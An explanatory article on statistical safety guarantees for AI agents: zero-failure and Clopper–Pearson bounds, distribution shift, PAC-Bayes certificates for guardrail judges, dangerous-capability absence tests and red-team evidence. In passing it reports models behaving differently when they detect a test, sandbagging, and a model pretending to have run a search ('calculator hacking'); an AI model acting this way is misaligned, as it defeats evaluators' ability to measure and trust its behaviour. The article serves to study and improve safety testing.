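# Statistical safety guarantees for AI systems that influence their own inputs

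## What a statistical safety guarantee claims and what it assumes

A statistical safety guarantee is a claim, based on a random sample of test cases, that an AI system will fail no more often than a stated rate. The failure might be a chatbot giving instructions for a crime, or an agent (a system that acts through software tools over many steps) deleting the wrong database. Part of the appeal is that testers don't need access to the system's internals. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and a domain of inputs. Statistical tools would then compute an upper bound on the failure rate from samples alone. The certificate holds only within that domain, and it doesn't cover deliberate attacks because the tools treat failures as random accidents.

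Developers can use such a bound as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the usual definition, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes from older safety-critical industries, the argument covers one application in one operating environment.

### From the sample to deployment

Take an office agent that reads mail, edits documents and sends messages for an employee. Its developer draws 3,000 tasks at random from a large pool, lets the agent work through each one, and finds no harmful action anywhere. One complete task attempt, from first input to last action, is an *episode*. The distribution that supplies the episodes is the *test distribution*. By a standard calculation, the clean record supports the claim that the agent does harm in fewer than 0.1% of episodes under that distribution, at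 95% confidence. (If the true rate were 0.1% or more, a clean run of 3,000 would turn up at most about one time in twenty.)

So far the developer has learned something about the test pool, but the employer cares about the *deployment distribution*, the episodes the agent will encounter in use. Applying the test result to deployment requires a further premise, the *linking assumption*. Its simplest form is that the test and deployment distributions are the same.

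Engineers outside AI state this premise openly. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) list the conditions that IEC 61508, a functional safety standard, attaches to statistical testing. The first is that the test data have the same distribution as the demands the system meets in operation. Testers at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain ran its protection system software through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands. That claim depends on the simulated incidents occurring in roughly the same proportions as real ones would.

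Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, separates the same two steps for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke failures. A sample can be large enough to estimate the failure rate on the test inputs precisely even if those inputs misrepresent actual use, and a larger sample of the same kind doesn't correct the misrepresentation. Kaur also points out that a measured harm rate depends on the scoring rule and the way prompts are sampled, as well as on the model.

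### Independent cases, exchangeable cases and drift

The first step, from the sample to the test distribution, needs its own assumption about how the test cases are related. Usually the assumption is that they are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that every case is drawn from the same distribution and none depends on the others.

Independence is easy to lose without noticing. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) submitted nine chemical substances ten times each to three language models and got 267 usable results. Ten runs on one substance share whatever makes that substance easy or hard, so the researchers could only place the effective sample size between 9 and 267. Similarly, the office agent's developer could reach 3,000 episodes by running 30 tasks 100 times each, but this would give far weaker evidence than 3,000 separate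 draws.

For some guarantees a weaker assumption is enough. Cases are *exchangeable* if their joint distribution stays the same when someone reorders them, that is, if for every permutation $\sigma$

$$P(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)=P(Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n)}).$$

All i.i.d. cases are exchangeable, but exchangeable cases are not always i.i.d. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (Dewolf, 2024) illustrates the difference with an urn of three red and two green marbles, drawn without replacement. The draws are dependent, because drawing a red marble first lowers the chance of red on the next draw from 3/5 to 2/4. They are still exchangeable, because reordering a sequence of colours doesn't change its probability: red then green has probability 3/5 × 2/4, green then red has probability 2/5 × 3/4, and both equal 3/10.

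A drifting series is neither independent nor exchangeable. Suppose the difficulty of the office agent's tasks shifts a little from each week to the next, upwards more often than downwards. Each week's difficulty depends on the previous week's, so the cases are not independent. December's tasks also have a different distribution from January's. Dewolf proves that exchangeable cases must all have the same distribution, so these cases are not exchangeable either.

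Exchangeability alone limits the probability of a clean test followed immediately by a harmful deployment episode, whatever the agent's true failure rate. If 3,000 test episodes and one deployment episode are exchangeable, the event "only the last episode is harmful" has the same probability as "only the first is harmful", "only the second is harmful", and so on. These 3,001 events exclude each other, so each has probability at most 1/3,001. The linking assumption is now the premise that the deployment episode could have changed places with any of the test episodes.

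A developer can check that premise once some deployment cases exist, but there are usually none before release. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the permutation test. The developer computes a statistic, such as the difference in average score between the test group and the deployment group, then reshuffles the pooled cases many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. If this happens in only a small fraction of the shuffles, that is evidence against exchangeability. *Exchangeability Tests*, part of the documentation for the statistics library MAPIE, explains that no single test catches every violation.

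### Two inequalities for distributions that differ

Demanding identical distributions is asking a lot. Two simple inequalities let a developer get by with less, at a price.

The first uses the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable a case is under one distribution than under another. Write $P$ for the test distribution, $Q$ for the deployment distribution, and $h(x)$ for the probability that the agent does harm on case $x$. Suppose no case is more than $G$ times as probable in deployment as in testing. If the harm rate in testing is at most $b$, then

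$$\sum_x Q(x)\,h(x)\;\le\;G\sum_x P(x)\,h(x)\;\le\;G\,b.$$

With $b$ = 0.1% and $G$ = 20, the bound for deployment is 2%.

The second uses the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap (*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, 2026). Because $h(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, its average differs between $P$ and $Q$ by at most this distance. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) applies the same fact to classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour in response. So if the distance is at most $d$, the deployment rate is at most $b + d$. With $d = 0.02$, that gives 2.1%.

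The two answers nearly agree only because of the particular numbers used. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of systems that may decline to answer, out-of-scope requests make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the traffic used to represent deployment. They are therefore about 2.9 times as common in deployment, while the distance between the two mixtures is about 0.12. If nothing else differed, a 0.1% bound would become 0.29% by the first inequality and about 12% by the second.

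The distance can also be more useful than the ratio. Suppose 2% of the office agent's deployment episodes involve a payroll system that never came up in testing, and everything else matches. No finite $G$ exists, because something impossible in the test now happens, but the distance is only 0.02 and the 2.1% bound still holds. Further testing on the old pool can never lower that bound below 2%. But with a ratio of 20, a clean run of 60,000 episodes instead of 3,000 would lower the deployment bound to about 0.1%.

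A developer can't get $G$ or $d$ from the test results. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) require a known, bounded ratio between the deployment and test distributions of tasks, and they show how a tester who controls the sampling can guarantee the bound. Mixing tasks from the deployment distribution into the test with weight 1/20 caps the ratio at 20, whatever the rest of the test contains. The tester must be able to sample from the deployment distribution to do this, which is often the hard part.

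Bishop and Povyakalo show how a wrong guess about usage affects the bound. In their example, 3,000 failure-free tests are spread over five classes of demand, with only six tests (0.2%) in the rarest. If that class made up 10.2% of real demands, the ratio of its real share to its tested share would be 51, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to about 5%, or 4% by exact calculation. Adding 300 tests to that class would have held the bound to about 0.22%. A developer can therefore limit the increase with relatively few extra tests of any class that might turn out to be common, but only if the developer has thought of that class.

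*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) also gives some evidence of how large the gap gets in practice. The researchers took conversations from an earlier OpenAI model's deployment, generated the next reply with the new model, and compared the misbehaviour rates with those they measured after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the measured rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and measured 35.2, a factor of 21. The forecasts were estimates, not upper bounds, but this error suggests that $G$ = 20 is not unreasonably large.

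Williams and colleagues traced that error mainly to differences between the simulated and the real environment, rather than to users asking for different things. They calculated that with a perfect simulation their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This matters for the inequalities because both use the same $h(x)$ in testing and deployment. If a "case" is only the opening request, a tool that responds differently in deployment changes $h(x)$, and comparing requests will not reveal the change. *Available Guardrails* reports the same problem for prediction systems, where ratios between inputs cannot correct for a change in the outcomes attached to those inputs if the input distribution stays the same.

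One solution is to define a case as the whole episode, including tool responses. The record of the episode then determines whether harm occurred, and every difference between test and use is a difference between $P$ and $Q$. But the developer must now defend a value of $G$ or $d$ for complete episodes, which is much harder to estimate than the mix of opening requests.

### How a system comes to shape its inputs

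The distributions can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the system, such as the season or a change of customers. The harder cases are those in which the system has a hand in the difference. It can happen in these ways:

- An agent's actions within an episode determine what it sees next, as when a message it sends brings a reply.
- Developers use earlier data to choose later inputs, or to choose the agent's *policy*, the rule or distribution by which it picks actions given what it has seen.
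- People and other software adapt to the system after release, for instance by handing it harder tasks or checking its work less.
- Attackers react to it, looking for inputs that get through and sending more of them.
- The model itself reacts to signs of a test and behaves differently there than in use.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of failure modes, notes that a policy can change the situations a system encounters while the environment's rules stay fixed, and that a difference in distribution does not by itself establish failure. When a bound no longer carries over, the developer no longer knows the failure rate in deployment, but that rate may still be acceptable. Sometimes the developer can also account for the difference explicitly. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theory of runtime safety for agents, does this for attackers. A bound calibrated on harmless traffic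 stops holding once an attacker shifts the inputs, unless it includes an extra term for the shift.

### Why the same influence can leave a guarantee intact

The first route looks the most damaging. When a self-driving car brakes, the braking affects what its sensors pick up next. For this reason, Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, accept that treating successive calls to a car's safety monitor as i.i.d. is "only approximate, at best". The office agent's inputs also depend on its earlier actions at every step after the first. For example, when it asks a colleague to approve a payment, the reply becomes its next input.

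But the developer sampled episodes, and episodes can be independent of each other even when the steps inside them are not. The probability of an episode is the chance of the opening task, times the chance of each action given everything before it, times the chance of each response given the action. The likelihood ratio is the episode's probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test. If the agent follows the same policy in both settings, the action terms cancel. If colleagues and tools also respond in the same way, the response terms cancel too, leaving only the ratio for the opening task. If each opening task is equally likely in both settings, the likelihood ratio is 1. The 0.1% bound then carries over unchanged, however strongly the agent steers its own episodes, because the test episodes already include that steering and its consequences.

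Now suppose colleagues respond differently in deployment than in testing. Simulated colleagues in testing approve one dubious payment request in 100, while real colleagues, who are busy and have come to trust the agent, approve one in five. For episodes with one such request, the likelihood ratio reaches 20, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 2%. The agent's policy and its degree of influence are the same as before, so the increase comes entirely from how colleagues respond.

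An agent's actions in one episode can also affect the next. Bishop and Povyakalo can treat tests of a nuclear protection system as independent because operators normally reset it after each reactor trip, so the software always starts from the same state. A developer can do the same for the office agent by restoring its mailbox and files before every test. But if the deployed agent keeps its mailbox between tasks, its 500th episode starts from a state that the previous 499 helped to produce, and the test included no such starting states. The developer could also reset the deployed agent between tasks, or could test long runs without resetting the mailbox. Testing long runs provides much less evidence from the same number of episodes, because 3,000 episodes in runs of 500 amount to six independent trials.

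## Bounds on failure rates from random tests

If 3,000 independent episodes produce no failures, the developer can rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above 0.1% per episode. By the same calculation, six runs of 500 episodes with no failures would rule out only rates above 39% per run.

### The zero-failure bound

Let $p$ be the probability that the office agent does harm in one episode from the test distribution. The developer fixes the number of episodes, $n$, before starting. If the episodes are independent, the probability that all of them are clean is the product of the separate probabilities:

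$$P(\text{all clean})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(\text{episode } i \text{ is clean})\qquad\text{(uses independence)}$$

If they also share one distribution, every factor equals $1-p$:

$$P(\text{all clean})=(1-p)^n\qquad\text{(uses identical distribution)}$$

The larger $p$ is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

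For 3,000 episodes, this gives a bound of 0.0998%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same formula for false alarms in software that flags AI-written text. It calculates that a sample with no false alarms must have a size of at least 2,995 to bring the bound below 0.1%.

Each marked line can fail for a different reason. If the 3,000 episodes are 30 tasks run 100 times each, and repeats of a task always have the same outcome, the product has only 30 separate factors and the bound rises to 9.5%. Correlated prompts cause a milder form of the same problem. Episodes also stop being independent when a tester adapts each prompt to the last reply, although some bounds remain valid under dependence.

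The guarantee weakens less if the episodes are not identically distributed than if they are not independent. Suppose the episodes are independent but have different failure probabilities $p_i$ with average $\bar p$. The probability of seeing no failures is the product of the factors $1-p_i$, which is at most $(1-\bar p)^n$ because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. The 0.1% bound therefore still holds for the average failure rate over the tested episodes. But if the developer spread the tests evenly over a year in which the tasks grew harder, the failure rate in December could be much higher than that average. The 250 December tests alone would support a bound of only 1.2%.

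Testers can arrange for the assumptions to hold. *CORE-RL* (2026), an evaluation method for control policies, draws each episode's starting state and random disturbances independently of other episodes. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) counts an entire input of about 43,700 events as a single trial, which passes only if the model reads every event correctly. Errors within an input may depend on each other, but the inputs are drawn independently.

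### The rule of three and the Clopper–Pearson interval

Taking logarithms of $(1-p)^n=0.05$ gives $-n\ln(1-p)=\ln 20\approx 3$. Since $-\ln(1-p)$ is slightly larger than $p$, the bound is just under $3/n$. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this *rule of three* in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and recommended it for samples above 30.

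The table gives exact sample sizes. Its 99% figures for rates of 1% or higher also appear in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean episodes needed at 95% confidence | Clean episodes needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

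Smaller samples are more likely to miss rare events. An event with a true rate of 1% has a 38% chance of never appearing in 96 episodes, according to the same protocol's calculation.

If the test does turn up failures, the developer needs the general version, the *Clopper–Pearson* limit. After $k$ failures in $n$ episodes, the upper limit is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}=0.05.$$

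The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures. With $k=0$ it is $(1-p)^n$. One harmful episode in 3,000 gives a limit of 0.16%, and two give 0.21%. To claim a limit of 0.1% with one failure, the developer would need about 4,740 episodes and would have to choose that number in advance. Adding episodes because a failure has appeared changes the bound's error rate, so the developer would need a sequential method.

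*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives the short proof that the limit is valid. The limit can fall below the true rate only when a sample has so few failures that the chance of seeing that few or fewer was less than 5%. Such samples occur at most 5% of the time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains that the error is usually a little rarer than 5% because failures come in whole numbers.

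The full Clopper–Pearson interval also has a lower limit. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error on each side, so for 0 failures in 3,000 tests it runs from zero to 0.12%. A lower limit of zero gives the developer no information. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when harmful text is rare, getting a lower limit above zero takes an extremely large sample.

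Adding up several such bounds can give a looser total than the evidence supports. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine rule-of-three bounds. Suppose the developer tracks five kinds of harm and sees none of them in 3,000 episodes. Five separate bounds of 0.1% add up to 0.5%. But because no episode contained any of the five harms, the same data directly support a bound of 0.1% on all five together.

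### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the random sampling. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass at most about one such test in twenty. This does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this particular agent's rate is below 0.1%, or that the agent will run without failures.

The confidence level also doesn't measure how likely the linking assumption is to hold, because the derivation of the bound doesn't involve deployment. A clean test with simulated colleagues gives the same bound at the same 95% confidence, however often real colleagues approve dubious payments. Another 30,000 clean episodes of that kind would push the bound below 0.01% but wouldn't make the simulated colleagues any more like real ones.

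### Hoeffding's bound

Some tests use a graded score, such as the severity of a mistake on a scale from 0 to 1, and the binomial calculation doesn't apply to those. Hoeffding's inequality covers any loss between 0 and 1. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, state it in this form: with probability at least $1-\beta$ over the sample,

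$$R\le \hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}},$$

where $R$ is the true average loss and $\hat R$ the average in the test. For 0 failures in 3,000 and $\beta=0.05$, the bound is 2.2%, about 22 times looser than the zero-failure bound. The inequality has to hold even for a loss that varies as much as a coin flip, whose sample averages wander by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. A record of rare failures varies far less. Getting to 0.1% by Hoeffding's route would take about 1.5 million clean episodes.

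A sharper inequality closes the gap. It uses the binary divergence, a measure of how far apart two failure rates are:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

When $R$ exceeds $\hat R$, the condition is $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R\,\|\,R)\le\ln(1/\beta)/n$. If no test fails, the left side is $-\ln(1-R)$, and solving for $R$ gives exactly the zero-failure bound. So a developer with pass-or-fail results has no reason to use the 2.2% bound.

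### Choosing a system by its test results

All of this assumes that the developer chose the agent before the test. Suppose the developer writes 100 versions of the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions), runs every version on the same 3,000 episodes, and picks one that caused no harm in any of them. If each version's true rate of harm is 0.1% of episodes, each has about a 5% chance of causing none in the test. If their failures are unrelated, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one version will cause none, and the developer will then wrongly claim a rate below 0.1%.

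The repair is to bound the chance that *any* bad candidate gets through. A candidate whose failure rate is above $b$ has a clean record with probability at most $(1-b)^n\le e^{-nb}$. For 100 candidates, the chance that at least one such candidate is clean is at most $100\,e^{-nb}$, however their results are related. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$b=\frac{\ln 100+\ln 20}{3{,}000}\approx 0.25\%.$$

This is a *PAC bound* (short for "probably approximately correct"), a limit on the error rate that holds with a stated probability over the random sample. It covers all 100 candidates at once, so the developer may choose among the clean ones by any rule. This coverage requires the extra $\ln 100$, which loosens the bound. Alternatively, the developer can test only the chosen candidate on 3,000 fresh episodes, and if those are clean too, the bound returns to 0.1%.

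*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to guardrails, which are language models that block or allow requests according to a system prompt. One of its procedures generates 20 candidate prompts from training data, then uses separate labelled attacks to compute a Clopper–Pearson limit on each prompt's rate of missed attacks. Each limit uses one twentieth of the error allowance. Among the prompts whose limits meet the target, the procedure picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests. The paper sets targets of 10%, 20% and 30% for missed attacks, and every certified prompt stayed within its target on held-out test data. In four of the twelve prompt-injection settings the procedure certified no prompt, as it should when no candidate has enough evidence behind it.

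The candidate list must exist before anyone looks at the certification data, and it must include rejected candidates. Jawad and colleagues also warn that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate the certificate.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. With a million versions instead of 100, it would be 0.56%. But when training picks the system, the candidates are all possible settings of the model's parameters, and weighting them equally makes the bound useless. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by giving the candidates unequal weights.

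Before seeing the sample, the developer chooses a *prior*, which spreads a total weight of 1 over the candidates. After seeing the sample, the developer chooses a second distribution over the candidates, the *posterior*, which may put all its weight on the one system to be deployed. Neither distribution has to describe anybody's beliefs. The *divergence penalty*, written $\mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{prior})$, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. If the posterior puts all its weight on one candidate $h$, the penalty is $\ln(1/\text{prior}(h))$, which is small when the prior gave $h$ a lot of weight.

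One standard version holds with probability at least $1-\beta$ for every posterior at once:

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat R\,\|\,R)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{prior})+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\beta}}{n}.$$

With equal weights on the 100 system prompts, the penalty is $\ln 100$ again, and a selected prompt with no failures in the sample gets a bound of 0.40%, which is looser than 0.25% because the formula also covers posteriors that mix candidates. If the developer had put half the prior weight on that prompt, the bound would be 0.27%. A badly chosen prior loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, unless the developer adjusted the prior after seeing the sample.

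### Certificates for language models used as safety judges

In November 2026, Lamb, Torr and Rudner used this method to certify language models that judge whether a prompt and its response are safe. They fine-tuned five of these guardrail models, from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, each through an adaptor, a small set of added parameters. They then rounded each adaptor's values and compressed them into a file. Their prior gives more weight to shorter files, with a penalty of about $\ln 2\approx0.69$ per bit.

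The bound depended almost entirely on file length. Ordinary LoRA adaptors, a widely used type, took between 0.8 and 28 million bits on the largest dataset, and the resulting bound was always 100%, which guarantees nothing. Lamb and colleagues therefore introduced LoRA-GT, a much smaller type that stores one scaling factor for the whole model instead of one per layer. In one configuration, this cut the stored values from 576 bits to 80. The ranges below cover the five LoRA-GT judges, at 95% confidence.

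| Dataset | Labelled examples | Certified upper bound on error rate | Error rate on separate test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% |

On BeaverTails the bounds are close to the measured error, so better mathematics could tighten them only slightly. The judges are wrong about one time in six. These error rates also combine false alarms and missed harm. If 10% of responses were harmful, a judge that labeled every response safe would have an error rate of only 10%, so even the best figure in the table puts no useful limit on missed harm.

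The method's advantage is that it uses the same examples for training and certification. Holding out a very small validation set gave much looser bounds, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. On the two smallest datasets, though, the ordinary validation bound was tighter once the researchers held out about 10% of the data. A developer who can easily produce thousands of new test cases has little use for PAC-Bayes.

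Lamb and colleagues explicitly state the linking assumption that each certificate applies to one distribution of prompt–response pairs. The *generator* (the model whose outputs the judge checks), its decoding settings, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts together determine that distribution. They state that changing the generator, the decoding settings or the prompt distribution requires recomputing the certificate. For a fixed adaptor, recomputing takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. The distribution may contain attacks, as Egida's does, provided deployment draws from the same distribution.

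The BeaverTails responses come from a single older model, Alpaca-7B, so the 16.9% bound applies only to judging that model's replies. The Egida responses come from ten models, and the certificate for the mixture doesn't transfer to any one of them. Even if each model had supplied an equal share, the likelihood ratio between one model's responses and the mixture could be as high as 10. Multiplying the 36% bound by 10 gives more than 100%, which doesn't limit the failure rate.

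### Testing whether a dangerous capability is absent

The same arithmetic applies when the event being counted is a model's success at a dangerous task. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), use a one-sided hypothesis test to decide whether a model lacks a dangerous capability. The tester sets a threshold success rate $p_0$, such as one working cyberattack per 1,000 attempts, and starts from the hypothesis that the model succeeds at least that often. The tester may declare the capability absent only if the results would be improbable under that hypothesis. If the model never succeeds in $n$ trials, this requires $(1-p_0)^n\le 0.05$, so a threshold of one in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a success.

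Many evaluations reverse the burden of proof and treat a failure to find the capability as reassurance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. A hundred attempts without finding the capability, for example, can't support a threshold below about 3%. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) applies a similar standard to studies that measure how much a model helps people do harm. Researchers should say beforehand how large an effect would matter and then show that the real effect is smaller, because a statistically non-significant difference between people with and without the model is not evidence of safety.

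A test that allows no successes can also fail a fairly safe model. If the true rate is 0.02%, a fifth of the threshold, the chance of 3,000 clean trials is only 55%. Testers who want such models to pass reliably need larger tests that tolerate a few successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer a sequential version of these larger tests, which compares how well the results so far fit the threshold rate and some lower rate, and stops once the evidence for either is strong enough. When the capability is absent, it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. No sequential rule can declare the capability absent after fewer than 2,995 clean trials without raising the error rate. A rule that did so after 2,000 would be wrong more than 13% of the time for a model exactly at the threshold.

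Testing many capabilities brings back the selection problem. With ten capabilities all at the threshold and independent tests, the chance of at least one false "absent" verdict is about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi correct for this. With the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, each capability needs about 5,300 clean trials. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* advises using such corrections sparingly because they can hide real risks. The two recommendations are compatible because a correction makes the starting hypothesis harder to reject, which makes danger harder to detect if that hypothesis is "no effect" but safety harder to declare if it is "the model is capable".

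Neither test shows whether the testers elicited the model's full capability. In its outline of an argument from inability, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for evidence that the evaluation guarded against weak prompting and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). It also expects confidence in the argument to drop as the results approach the danger threshold.

### The limits of failure-free testing

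A bound of 0.1% may be useful for an office agent. But an agent that handles a million episodes a day could do harm 1,000 times a day and still stay within that bound. Supporting a bound of one in a million takes about three million test episodes without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made the classic argument that this kind of testing can't establish extremely low failure rates. Their main example was the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

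They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude after $t_0$ hours without a failure. In their Bayesian analysis, the probability of surviving a further $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

With $t=t_0$ this probability is one half, so a system that has run without failure has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see that many, which takes about 114,000 years. The rule of three requires three times as many hours for 95% confidence, and Littlewood and Strigini note that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten.

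They also considered whether the development method's track record could make up the shortfall. If a method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, an observer who started out ignorant should expect the next success with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is 91% after nine successes. Combining this record with a failure-free test helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. They also point out that repairing a fault can introduce a worse one, so confidence after a repair has to come largely from a new period of running without failure. The same applies when a developer rewrites the office agent's prompt after a failure.

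Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject other writers' claim that the paper set a fixed limit, often given as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The paper showed how much failure-free operation is needed to support a given claim at a given confidence level, and how much testing is feasible depends on the system and the budget. Faster computers have since made very long simulated tests feasible. As the sampling error shrinks, they argue, confidence in the claim becomes limited by other doubts, such as whether the test equipment and the method of recognising failures can be trusted. They would treat those doubts as probabilities too. On that approach, a developer who gives the linking assumption a 90% chance of being true can't get more than 90% confidence in the deployment claim from this argument, whether the test had 3,000 episodes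 or three million.

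## Estimates from red teaming and forecasts of rare failures

Red-teamers choose inputs that are likely to make a system fail, so their success rate doesn't estimate how often users will encounter failures. A red-team result can still change the odds that the system is a safer model rather than a more dangerous one. Kaur calculates how much those odds change when a test finds no failures.

### How much a clean result shifts the odds

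Suppose a model gives harmful replies to either 0.1% of the test prompts or half as many, 0.05%. Kaur uses a halving because it is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. If the higher rate is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent prompts, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

$\Lambda$ is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. The tester multiplies the earlier odds on the higher rate by $\Lambda$ to get the new odds. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, which gives $\Lambda=0.77$. A clean result would then lower a tester's probability for the higher rate from 50% to 44%.

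For small $p$, $\ln\Lambda\approx-np/2$, so for a fixed number of prompts the ratio approaches 1 as harm becomes rarer. The 520 prompts would produce an average of 0.52 harmful replies at the higher rate and 0.26 at the lower rate, so a clean run is likely either way. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the averages are 5.2 and 2.6, and the ratio is 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. With rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, the ratio is 0.97. Comparing a rate of 0.1% with a rate of zero doesn't help much, since a clean run of 520 still gives a ratio of 0.59.

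The table gives Kaur's figures for the number of clean, independent prompts that different standards require. The 5% row is the zero-failure bound again.

| What a clean result should do | Higher rate 1% | Higher rate 0.1% | Higher rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds on the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Have at most a 5% chance of occurring at the higher rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
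| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Which row applies depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it would be 100 times as bad, a tester who starts with even odds should demand the hundredfold cut. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't even halve the odds once the harm rate falls below about 0.0014%. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

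A single harmful reply among the 520 prompts multiplies the odds on the 0.1% rate by 1.54, so it is slightly more informative than a clean run would be. But if the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a single harmful reply is evidence for the safer model, because either model would usually produce more than one.

Kaur applied the same arithmetic to eight published test suites with between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight are large enough to meet the 5% standard at a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough at 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would give no harmful replies on AdvBench 59% of the time. Comparing two models is harder than bounding the rate of one. The suites would have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, and an 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model.

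These calculations use assumed harm rates and suite sizes, so they don't rank the suites by quality. Two of the eight suites don't measure compliance with harmful requests. XSTest's 250 prompts check for needless refusals of safe requests, and SafetyBench, the largest suite, is a multiple-choice test.

### What counts as one trial

All these figures count independent trials. Suppose an expert spends a day trying to get the office agent to pay a fake invoice. The agent refuses, so the expert adds a forged approval, then a deadline, then a plea from a supposed director, and gives up after 100 messages. Kaur counts this as one trial, because the expert wrote each message in response to the last reply. Treating the messages as 100 independent trials would give an upper bound of 3% on the success rate per message. One failed campaign gives an almost uninformative upper bound of 95% on the success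 rate per campaign.

A guarantee is still possible when attackers adapt during a campaign, just as it is when an agent influences its own episode, if each whole campaign counts as one trial. If all 59 campaigns in a test fail, and each starts afresh with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes, the developer can bound the success rate of such campaigns at 5% with 95% confidence. The bound covers only campaigns from the same source, so it is weak evidence about attackers with more skill or time.

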